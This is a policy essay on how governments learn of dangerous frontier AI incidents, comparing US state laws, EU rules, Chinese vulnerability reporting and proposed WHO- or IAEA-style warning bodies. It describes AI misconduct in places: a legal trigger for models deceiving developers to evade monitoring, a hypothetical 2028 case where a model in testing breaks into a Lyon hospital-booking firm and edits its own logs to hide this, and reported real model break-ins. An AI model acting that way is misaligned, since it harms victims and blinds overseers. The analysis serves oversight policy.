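The American state laws resemble one another because New York and Illinois adopted a template that California wrote, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's governor signed changes on 27 March 2026 that brought the state's definitions closer to California's, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states now define "catastrophic risk" the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. Their deadlines still differ, and a developer has five times as long to report to California as to New York.

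All three states set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, including any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". Nothing in that phrase restricts it to American agencies. If a model interfered with a hospital in Lyon, the phrase would most naturally include the French authorities, although no court has tested this reading.

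South Korea's act, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, set up a system for responding to safety incidents and file the results with the ministry. The government therefore learns regularly about companies' precautions, but the act sets no fixed deadline for reporting a particular event. China regulates incidents separately from software flaws, and since November 2025 its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

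### Capability or harm

Very few of these laws would produce an early warning. The four events that count as a "critical safety incident" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
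- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Lawful activity by the US federal government doesn't count.

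Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is hurt. None of the three states requires an incident report about a model that could shut down a power company but hasn't tried to. They also don't require one when a model has broken into a company and stolen data, unless it deceived its developer or the damage was enormous. On that reading, California probably would not have required a report of the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

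The states get some information about unreleased models by another route. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest thing American law has to an early warning, because they can describe a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has used. But a company that finishes an assessment the day after it files may legally wait three months to report it, which would be three-quarters of a four-month lead time or 43% of a seven-month one. The duty also covers only assessments that the company chose to make or promised in its own safety framework.

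The internal-use summaries are also less likely to be shared than the incident reports. The California section that lets officials share reports, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers critical safety incidents and employee complaints but doesn't mention the summaries. Illinois's section covers only incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly lets the state's new office share both incident reports and summaries, and keeps them exempt from public-records requests afterward. So New York may be the American state best placed to warn a foreign government, though its office would still be acting in foreign relations, which the US Constitution leaves mainly to the federal government.

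None of the state laws limits its definition of catastrophic risk to American victims. If a model's attack killed 60 people in Poland, its developer would have to tell California officials, but California's law doesn't expressly allow those officials to tell the Polish government. California also protects employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but the protection doesn't mention foreign governments.

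Other countries will eventually learn something about these incidents from the states' annual reports. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's schedule of required reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The statutes require anonymous, combined figures, so a Polish official would learn how many incidents occurred but not which model caused them.

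The European Union has a capability trigger, but it depends mostly on computing power. A developer must notify Brussels within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. From this notice, Brussels learns that a large model exists or is coming, but not whether it can do anything dangerous, so the notice is less than a level 1 warning. The safety and security report is more useful. Signatories of the Code must give it to the AI Office before they put a model on the EU market, and in it they identify and analyse the model's serious risks and set out the safeguards.

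A developer can avoid that report by not selling the model in Europe, as happened with Mythos Preview. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) opens with the aim of improving the internal market. Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired two of the working groups for the chapter. Their criticism of the Mythos decisions in April partly concerned a case the Code was not designed to cover.

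### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict is over which events must be reported. EU rules may require a report on a break-in that California law doesn't count as an incident. The developer can report the break-in only to the EU, or it can use the broadest definition everywhere and report more than some laws require. Both options are legal, but the developer's lawyers have to check each event against several definitions, often while engineers are still working out what happened.

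Differing deadlines are similarly harmless, because a company that meets the shortest one has met them all. New York's 72-hour deadline can push a company to report facts that later prove wrong, but the states allow amended reports, and the Code calls for updates.

Reporting to several recipients also puts other people at risk, because any of the reports could leak. If a serious incident met every definition, the developer would write to the EU's AI Office, a national authority, California's emergency office, New York's financial regulator, and two bodies in Illinois. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. The developer can reduce the risk by sending less detail in the first report, since the states ask only for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved.

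In all three cases, the developer can obey every law by reporting more, sooner, and to more people. The laws contradict each other only when one state forbids what another requires. Suppose the EU requires a report on day five and the US prohibits the developer from sending it. The developer must then break one of the laws, unless a government grants an exception or the laws turn out to be narrower than they look.

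Secrecy orders and reporting duties often conflict less than they seem to. A secrecy order usually protects technical detail, such as how testers got a model to complete an attack, while a reporting duty may require much less. For example, a developer might be free to tell the French authorities which server to disconnect even if it could not describe the model. The two conflict completely only when the order covers the existence of the danger or the foreign law requires the secret details.

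### A break-in, day by day

Suppose it is 2028 and all of these laws are in force. A developer in San Francisco has signed the EU's Code and does business in New York and Illinois. On day 0, its security team discovers that during a test, an unreleased frontier model broke into a company in Lyon that books hospital appointments. The model copied patient records from the company's servers in France and California. Nobody has been hurt.

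The European duty is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS. The firm also finds it unclear whether the Act covers a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack software there. The developer could argue that it was running an internal test, and the Commission could reply that a test that ends on a hospital contractor's server has become a real-world one. The developer decides to report.

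On day 1 the developer telephones the company in Lyon. None of the laws in the table requires this call, since their reports go to public authorities and not to the victim. But it is the developer's most useful step, because the company can close the security hole that afternoon. The call also starts another deadline, because the EU's data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to tell its regulator after it learns of a breach of personal data.

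The developer does not yet owe any American state an incident report. On day 2 its engineers find that the model altered its own activity records to hide the break-in from the monitoring system. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the deception trigger applies and three more reporting deadlines start to run.

| Day | What falls due | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The Lyon company's report to the French data protection authority | 72 hours after the developer's call |
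| 5 | The developer's report to the EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 5 | Reports to New York and to the two Illinois bodies | 72 hours after the discovery on day 2 |
| 17 | Report to California | 15 days after the discovery on day 2 |
| 33 | First update to the AI Office | Four weeks after a report on day 5 |
| By about 90 | Summaries of internal-use risk to the three states, if the company has assessed it | Next quarterly filing |
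| 100 | Final report to the AI Office, if the company resolves the incident on day 40 | 60 days after it is resolved |

The schedule is crowded, but a company can keep to it. To be safe, the developer could send every authority a short report on day 5 and add details as it learned them. Oddly, officials in New York and Illinois, where the model attacked nothing, hear on day 5, while officials in California, where one of the servers is located, may not hear until day 17. The three states' duties are tied to the developer and its model, so their deadlines don't depend on where the damage occurred.

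### An order to say nothing abroad

Suppose that on day 3 the US government orders the developer to tell nobody outside the United States about the model or what it did. The June 2026 export-control letter did not go this far, since it left Anthropic free to talk about its models. An order to stay silent might rest on classification or on a broader reading of the export rules. The developer could challenge it in court, but day 5 would arrive before the court ruled.

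The American reports can still go out on days 5 and 17, but the report to the AI Office can't, and neither can its updates and the final report. If the developer obeys Washington, it breaches European law. Fines there can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026, as CMS explains. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation in California. Sending the European reports anyway could bring criminal charges at home against the developer and the employees who send them, so most companies would risk the European fine instead.

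The timing of the developer's call now matters more than any official deadline. In this scenario, the developer called the French company in Lyon on day 1, two days before Washington's order. The company knows about the break-in, the security hole is closed, and the company, which the order doesn't bind, reports to the French data protection authority on day 4. France learns of the break-in, but not that the model hid its tracks.

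If the developer had spent those two days investigating before calling the company in Lyon, the order would have stopped the call. The company would not know about the problem, and its own deadline would never start. The order, meant to protect American secrets, would also leave the company's server in California exposed, because the people who maintain it are in Lyon.

The developer could ask the US government for permission to send a notice limited to the server, the flaw and the repair. It could also ask CISA to contact its French counterpart. That would warn France but would not fulfil the developer's own duty to report to the AI Office. If the order allowed it, the developer could tell the AI Office that it has a report it is not allowed to send. The Code's staged reports would make a partial answer easier to accept, since regulators expect the first report to be incomplete. But Article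 55 has no exception for a company whose own government has told it to keep quiet, so the developer would depend on the AI Office choosing not to punish it.

### China's 48-hour rule and the Log4j flaw

Such a conflict has already affected software security. In September 2021, China began requiring makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

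That November a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that countless programs use to record their activity. The flaw let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to log a specially written line of text. On 24 November, following ordinary coordinated disclosure, Alibaba told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The flaw became public around 9 December, and attackers were soon using it worldwide.

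Chinese media reported on 22 December that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its partnership on sharing cyber threat information for six months because the company had not promptly reported the Log4j flaw to it. The 48-hour deadline binds only a product's maker, which Alibaba was not, and others who find a flaw are only encouraged to report it. The penalty was mild and involved no fine, but it showed Chinese security teams that they could be punished even if they followed international practice.

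The two duties differed in who had to be told, but they didn't contradict each other. Alibaba could have told Apache on 24 November and the ministry by the 26th, since the rules allowed it to tell the software's maker. But the ministry would then have known of the flaw about two weeks before the companies and governments around the world that used the software. Any government with hackers of its own could exploit a flaw as well as help repair it, and the other countries at risk would have had no say in whether the ministry was told.

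Such a rule affects what foreigners are willing to share. In 2025, Microsoft responded to this problem by no longer sending demonstration attack code to firms in countries with this kind of reporting duty. The effect could be much larger with AI, because one model can find thousands of flaws in a few weeks. If an American developer tells a Chinese software maker about a flaw, the developer should expect the ministry to know two days later. If the flaw is in a component that companies elsewhere also use, telling the Chinese firm last may be safest for everyone else. Hospitals in China would then get their repairs late, even though Beijing presumably wrote the law to protect them.

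The second half of the Chinese rules could directly conflict with European law. Suppose a Chinese developer sells a model in the EU, and the model uses an unpublished flaw in someone else's software to break into a German company. European law requires a report to the AI Office with the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, both of which involve the flaw. But the Chinese rules appear to forbid the developer from describing the flaw to the AI Office, because it is a foreign organisation and didn't make the software. The developer could report the attack and leave out the flaw until the software's maker had published a fix. We don't know whether EU regulators would accept such a report, because no such case is publicly known.

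The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a similar but narrower duty, requiring a product's maker to report a flaw within 24 hours if attackers are already exploiting it. This deadline is shorter than China's, but at least one attacker already knows about each flaw reported. The Chinese rule gives officials more valuable information because it covers flaws that may not be known to anyone else.

### Accepting another government's report

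The American states have a limited way to avoid duplicate reports. Each can recognise a federal law whose reporting rules are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal law then counts as complying with the state's. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the federal law must also require independent audits equivalent to those the state will demand from 2028. A federal law could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. New York would still require a copy of every report when the developer sends it to Washington.

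This route depends on Congress, which has not yet created a suitable reporting duty. It also excludes foreign laws, because all three statutes refer only to federal ones. Rewording them to include EU rules would not be enough. A developer that reported a cybersecurity breach on the fifth day, the Code's deadline, would meet California's 15-day deadline but miss New York's 72-hour one, so the European rule would not be "substantially equivalent" in New York. The EU would also be recognising laws that do not count an ordinary break-in as an incident. Mutual recognition can remove a duplicate report when two laws already require nearly the same thing, but it cannot resolve a contradiction between them.

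A more modest remedy is a common reporting form. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a framework of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident so that countries' records could be compared. Existing forms are similar enough to make a common one realistic. The three states ask the same four short questions. The report under the Code covers more, including a timeline, the harm done, the people affected, the model's role and the corrective steps. A developer could use its answers to the states as the first page of the European report.

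The form would cut paperwork, but it would not settle who receives it or when. It would also be designed for incidents, so a version for capabilities would need different fields, such as what the model did in tests, how much help it had, which kinds of system are exposed, when the developer expects others to catch up, and how far the recipient may pass the notice on. The last two rarely matter for an incident that is already over.

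A third possibility is for a company to file one report and let regulators share it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for incidents that companies must currently report under several EU laws. Within one legal system, this mainly requires computer systems and money. Between countries, each authority needs the power to send reports abroad and to protect those it receives. The EU has that power if it signs a confidentiality agreement with the other side. New York may have it, while California and Illinois would probably have to go through the federal government, which could decline.

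Sharing a report can also expose a company to punishment by another regulator. A developer that reports an incident to California knows that the state's penalties for most failures are small. If the report also went automatically to the EU's AI Office, the office could open an investigation that might lead to much larger fines. The Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes it as an open question whether this will hold in practice. Allowing the receiving regulator to use shared reports only to protect people would reassure companies, but it would also restrict the regulator best placed to punish a negligent one.

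### Would broader duties mean fewer warnings?

If most laws miss dangerous capabilities, governments could require reports after a wider range of events. The Frontier Model Forum warned on 12 May 2026 against doing this carelessly. The Forum is an industry body whose members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bear most of the new duties. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the formal reports that laws require after defined events from the continuous and mostly voluntary exchange of safety findings. It argues that near misses and other early signs belong in the voluntary channel, and that overly broad reporting requirements could discourage companies from using that channel.

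If an engineer's remark to a rival company's safety team could count as knowledge of a reportable event, lawyers at the engineer's company would plausibly tell the engineer to say less. Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern", including those involving weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements in its first year, but gives no figures and doesn't describe a case. In May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments, so only six companies were receiving information through the agreement.

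The brief's warning does not apply well to current American laws. They require reports in such narrow circumstances that a company could share a great deal without having to file one, and they cover only incidents involving the company's own models. If Anthropic tells Meta about a weakness in Claude, Meta does not have to report it. The warning applies better to a hypothetical law that required a report on every worrying test result, which could flood officials with notices.

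There is also evidence that voluntary notice is slow. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, though no broad mandatory trigger was deterring it. This is one incident at one company, but the Forum's brief contains no opposing example.

The two positions are easier to combine than the brief suggests. A law could set a few sharp capability thresholds, such as a model completing an entire attack on a realistic network without help, and leave everything below them to voluntary exchange. It could also state that sharing a finding through a recognised forum never creates a duty by itself. Such a law would meet the Forum's request for definitions tied to concrete thresholds, though the thresholds would have to change as models improved.

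The Forum has a stronger case about deadlines, because a report that must explain the root cause within three days will often be wrong. New York avoids this problem with a short form that covers only what happened and why it qualifies, and the Code avoids it with later updates. A sensible first notice about a capability would be even shorter, because the developer may need weeks to find out which products the model can attack.

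### When one government forbids the report

None of these remedies helps a developer whose government has ordered it to stay silent. The usual legal answer is a national-security exception. The state laws let developers remove details from published documents to protect "the national security of the United States". They also require state officials to consider national security before passing on a report, though in New York this is optional. If every country's law had the same exception for its own security, a US order to stay silent would excuse a developer under US law but not under EU law.

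An exception for foreign secrecy orders would remove the contradiction, but the orders would then block the reports. Home governments would also have a reason to issue such orders more often, since the orders would no longer put their companies in breach of a foreign reporting duty. The exception would do less damage if it covered only part of the report. Governments could agree that an order may delay test results, methods and the model's identity, but never the instructions a victim needs to protect itself. In the Lyon example, the developer would tell the company which server to repair, and the AI Office would learn that a fuller report existed and when Washington would reconsider the order. The home government could still delay the details, but it could no longer hide that something had happened, which some officials will consider the most sensitive fact.

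Governments have used agreements to settle a milder conflict between their laws, but the process took years. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the company fought it up to the Supreme Court. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets the United States sign agreements with other countries about such demands and gives companies a way to object when a demand would break a partner country's law. The agreement with Britain, one of America's closest allies, was signed in October 2019 and took effect three years later. A conflict over a secrecy order on a dangerous model would have to be resolved within the five days that the Code allows, or at the latest within the few months before other developers catch up.

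## Would an international warning body do better?

A treaty could settle in advance what governments must tell each other about dangerous AI, and a permanent body could receive the warnings and pass them on. No such body exists. In autumn 2026, two groups of governments and several hundred scientists called for parts of such a system, and Britain began planning its own agreement. Countries already report disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents under similar rules, and the results can help us judge the idea.

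### What governments and scientists have proposed

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a statement signed by 22 leaders and ministers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Only the quoted phrase covers dangerous capabilities that have not yet harmed anyone. Someone would have to tell the institution that a model had crossed a threshold before it could call a meeting, but the statement doesn't define any thresholds or make anyone responsible for reporting that one has been crossed. Støre compared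 the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the countries. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026), nor did Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By 13 October more than 30 countries had signed, most of them European (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea, but there is no public sign that the signatories have agreed on a threshold or begun to draft a treaty.

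France then produced its own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron's office published it after he held a video meeting on 9 November with about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers. Its commitments include stronger early warning systems and more exchange of information about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, and all but France had also signed the September statement. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of the three countries signed.

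OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call but not the September statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth. The criticism is fair, since anyone can sign the call and nobody enforces it.

The scientists' proposal came on 13 October in an open letter from about 400 researchers in 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Six days later it had 499 signatories, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). The letter asks companies to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default. It also asks for an international body to standardise safer ways of connecting them and to "record and track containment failures", as quoted in dpa-AFX's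 *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Companies would have to report each failure to the body, which would eventually make it public.

A registry like this would collect incident reports, so it would have no entry for a model that showed it could break into almost anything but stayed inside its test environment. An escape can still serve as an early warning to everyone except the first victim, because it reveals a skill that other models will soon have. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that the letter created no body and gave nobody legal power. One signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, compared the registry to the way the aviation industry learns from crashes, and said that countries could share reports without adopting the same rules. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton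 and Bengio, did not sign. He sees the recent break-ins mainly as engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. That view is compatible with a registry, since engineers also keep records of failures.

The nearest official counterpart is a "technology stability board", which Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with his G7 colleagues in September but which is still only an idea. It would cover model testing, evaluation and release, and include a way to report incidents, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

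### Britain's year in the G20 chair

Britain did not sign the September statement, possibly because it was preparing a plan of its own. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied at home, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports.

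On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee more detail. He wants a "Manchester Compact" with four parts: human control of AI systems, risk disclosure and incident reporting by developers, independent assessment, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that leaders would agree on the compact at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, and that AISI would publish draft technical standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait a year to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If open-weight models keep catching up as fast as AISI estimates, they will match the models that alarmed British officials in December 2026 well before the summit.

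Few people in government know what form the compact will take. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarises the accounts of Politico's sources, who described something like a "coalition of the willing" and expected Burnham to begin with private talks and make no substantial move in Miami. On 4 December King Charles launched a separate set of AI principles with executives from the large developers, but these aren't meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). As described so far, the compact would cover incident reports but would not require governments to warn each other about capabilities.

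### How the health and nuclear systems work

Two systems already require governments to share warnings. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs one under the International Health Regulations, which its members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the other under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

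| | Disease outbreaks | Nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that meets two of four tests: serious effects, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to bring travel or trade restrictions. A single case of smallpox and a few other diseases always counts | An accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety |
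| Who reports | The state where the event happens | The state responsible for the facility or activity |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | At once |
| Route | From a national contact office to the WHO | To the states at risk, directly or through the IAEA, and to the IAEA itself |
| What the body may pass on | In confidence, what other states need in order to respond. It normally holds back a state's own notice until an emergency, confirmed spread abroad or a similar condition justifies wider release | The notice, to member states and others who may be affected, with details on request. States may use these freely unless the sender gave them in confidence |
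| If the state stays silent | The WHO may act on other reports and ask the state to confirm them, with a first reply due in 24 hours | The IAEA can ask questions and offer help |

The 24-hour deadline for reporting a disease starts only once officials have assessed the event, and they may take up to 48 hours to assess it if it looks urgent. A state can therefore report an outbreak three days after its national officials first hear of it and still be on time. The nuclear convention allows no extra time for assessment, but it lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

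### How well states have kept the rules

Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after alarms had gone off that morning at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident exactly five months after the explosion. They could move quickly partly because the treaty required little of them, and partly because the IAEA had existed since 1957 and already had staff, members and a building.

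States have since been much better at reporting accidents they could not hide. Japan reported the 2011 Fukushima disaster to the IAEA, but gave so little detail that the agency's head flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for more. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected harmless amounts of radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported a release. Scientists who traced the ruthenium pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The convention gave the IAEA no way to settle the matter.

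China's handling of SARS was the main reason for the stronger health rules. The first cases appeared in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. The delay did not break the old rules, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

Even under the new rules, the WHO learned about the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice the city's health commission had posted online on 31 December 2019. The rule about reading unofficial sources helped, because it meant the WHO did not have to wait for Beijing to report the outbreak. The WHO asked China for confirmation on 1 January and got an answer on the 3rd, later than the rules allow. Chinese scientists had worked out the virus's genetic sequence by about 5 January, but no sequence was public until the 11th. Chinese health officials had told laboratories not to publish findings without permission.

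States hold back partly because reporting honestly can harm them. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. Under the regulations, states are supposed to keep such measures in proportion to the evidence, but the WHO can't punish a state that doesn't. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably conclude that it is safer to let another country report first.

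An international warning body can also be slow. Ebola was spreading in Guinea by the end of 2013, and Guinea's government reported it in March 2014. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. In emails that later became public, its staff had worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies.

### What is different about AI

Both systems depend on the state being able to find out what has happened on its own territory. Doctors report strange illnesses to a ministry, and a nuclear regulator has inspectors at the plant. But when an AI model shows a dangerous skill in a test, the company may be the only one that knows. A treaty requiring the United States to report a capability within 24 hours of assessing it won't work unless American law requires the company to tell the government, and existing state laws mostly don't. Governments may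 not know about incidents either. According to InfoCom, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies, and two of those companies learned of it from Anthropic.

Other countries also can't detect a dangerous capability in an unreleased model on its developer's servers. The Soviet government admitted to Chernobyl after radiation alarms went off in Sweden, and a state that hides an epidemic knows that sick travellers will eventually reveal it. In those cases, the prospect of exposure encourages honesty even where no treaty can compel it. AISI could measure the Astra models' hacking skills only because it had access to them. A warning body for AI would need testers with access, or it would know only what companies and home governments chose to tell it.

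The most awkward difference is that an AI warning can help an attacker, as a list of unpatched software would. News of a radioactive cloud doesn't help anyone make another one. A virus's genetic sequence could in theory be misused, but vaccine makers need it so urgently that the benefits of publishing it usually outweigh the risk. The WHO can send the same warning to nearly 200 states, but a body that sent a detailed cyber warning that widely should expect a leak.

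Warnings about AI are easier to share than warnings about disease in one respect. South Africa suffered for its honesty because other countries could close their borders to its people. A country that reports a dangerous model gives foreigners little reason to avoid its citizens, though they might avoid its AI companies, and foreign regulators might open investigations. The developer bears much of that loss, so the rules would have to keep both developers and governments willing to share warnings.

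### One body or a network of institutes

The argument for a single body is that someone would be responsible for handling warnings. Developers and governments would know where to send them, and the body could keep an up-to-date list of contacts in every country, including those with no AI institute. It could ask a silent government whether a rumour was true, which is awkward for an ally to ask. It could also compare notices from rival companies and see, for example, that three of them had encountered the same capability within a month.

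Komaitis calls testing and independent evaluation essential but doubts the need for a new global institution. His example is the internet, which no single organisation runs. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the network in 1988, the response was confused. The United States set up a coordination centre, but it did not become a world authority. Companies, universities and governments formed their own incident-response teams, and in 1990 a group of these teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange information across borders. Komaitis wants governments to follow the same order for AI, first building institutes in many countries that can test models and investigate incidents, then connecting them through common standards, secure ways to share sensitive material, and accreditation, so that each institute knows it can trust the others with that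 material.

He is right about the receiving end. Somebody in Nairobi has to understand a warning about water pumps and know which companies run them, and a headquarters in Geneva can't do that. The health regulations also depend on national capacity. They require every state to build up the ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, and many states have fallen short. Josephine Teo, the digital minister of Singapore, which signed the September statement, also said cooperation had to be backed by practical work, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

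His example works less well for finding the danger. The Morris worm reached the networks of the people who then fought it, so each team had something to report. An unreleased model stays inside the company, and fifty capable institutes without access would learn no more about it than one. Komaitis recognizes the problem. He notes that a few companies control the most advanced systems, and he lists controlled access to models among the things institutes need. But FIRST never needed such access, and a network has no obvious way to get it from a company or government that refuses.

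The two ideas are also less opposed than his title suggests. The health system is a network of national offices with a small central office that relays messages between them, and the IAEA's is much the same. A body that only forwarded notices would fit into the network Komaitis describes, and it could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes or the clearing house that researchers proposed for that network in 2024. His objection is strongest against an institution that would judge models itself, because governments might then stop building their own expertise and one mistake by the institution would mislead them all.

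AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects to waiting for a worldwide agreement. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said such an agreement would take years while companies carried on. He said governments should enforce existing European law and laws against hacking now, with prison for executives if necessary. Prosecuting a developer after a break-in might well make other developers more careful, but a hospital abroad would still not know what to disconnect next week. An agreement could also come sooner or later than he expects, depending on events. It took SARS to finish revising the health regulations, which had been up for revision since 1995, and Chernobyl to bring about the nuclear convention. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly says that rapid global progress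 on AI may be possible only in a crisis.

### American opposition

Most leading developers are American, so the US government's position matters more than any other. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 1 September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation while it competes with China, and prefers a voluntary code, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* explains that the United States skipped the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and declined to join a declaration that dealt partly with AI, though its quarrel with the host country was part of the reason. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

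The American argument is reasonable against a body that could license models or halt a release. Such a body would have power over companies whose home government answers to other voters, and rivals with seats on its board could use that power to slow American developers down. The argument is much weaker against a body that only relays warnings. Washington agreed in September to a channel with China for AI incidents and sent its Treasury secretary to Macron's meeting, so it does not object to all exchange. It would probably resist a duty to report capabilities, because that would take away its choice about when allies hear of an American model. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, describes the administration as divided at home even as it asks other countries to follow its lead.

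### The smallest version that could work

A minimal warning system needs a threshold, a list of recipients, a secure channel and a rule on onward sharing. It could do without inspectors, licences and penalties, as the nuclear convention does.

The threshold should be a test result, which for cyber could be completing a whole attack on an agreed practice network without help. Every leading model would soon pass, so testers would have to replace the network often. It would also make more sense to require only two notices for each network, one when the first model passes and another when a developer is about to release a passing model that anyone can download. The lead time would start with the first notice and end soon after the second. Biology would need a separate threshold, which would be harder to agree on because the test itself could be dangerous.

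Who received a warning would depend on how detailed it was. Every member, including countries without AI companies, would get the bare notice. With so many recipients it might well leak, so it would be worded to do little harm if published. Protective instructions would go only to countries that run the exposed systems, and test results only to institutes able to check them.

Under an international warning body, each government would name an office that answers day and night, as parties to the nuclear convention must. The IAEA runs regular exercises to check whether these offices reply, and an AI body should do the same. Monthly tests would have shown how slowly Services Australia read messages in the inbox that OpenAI wrote to.

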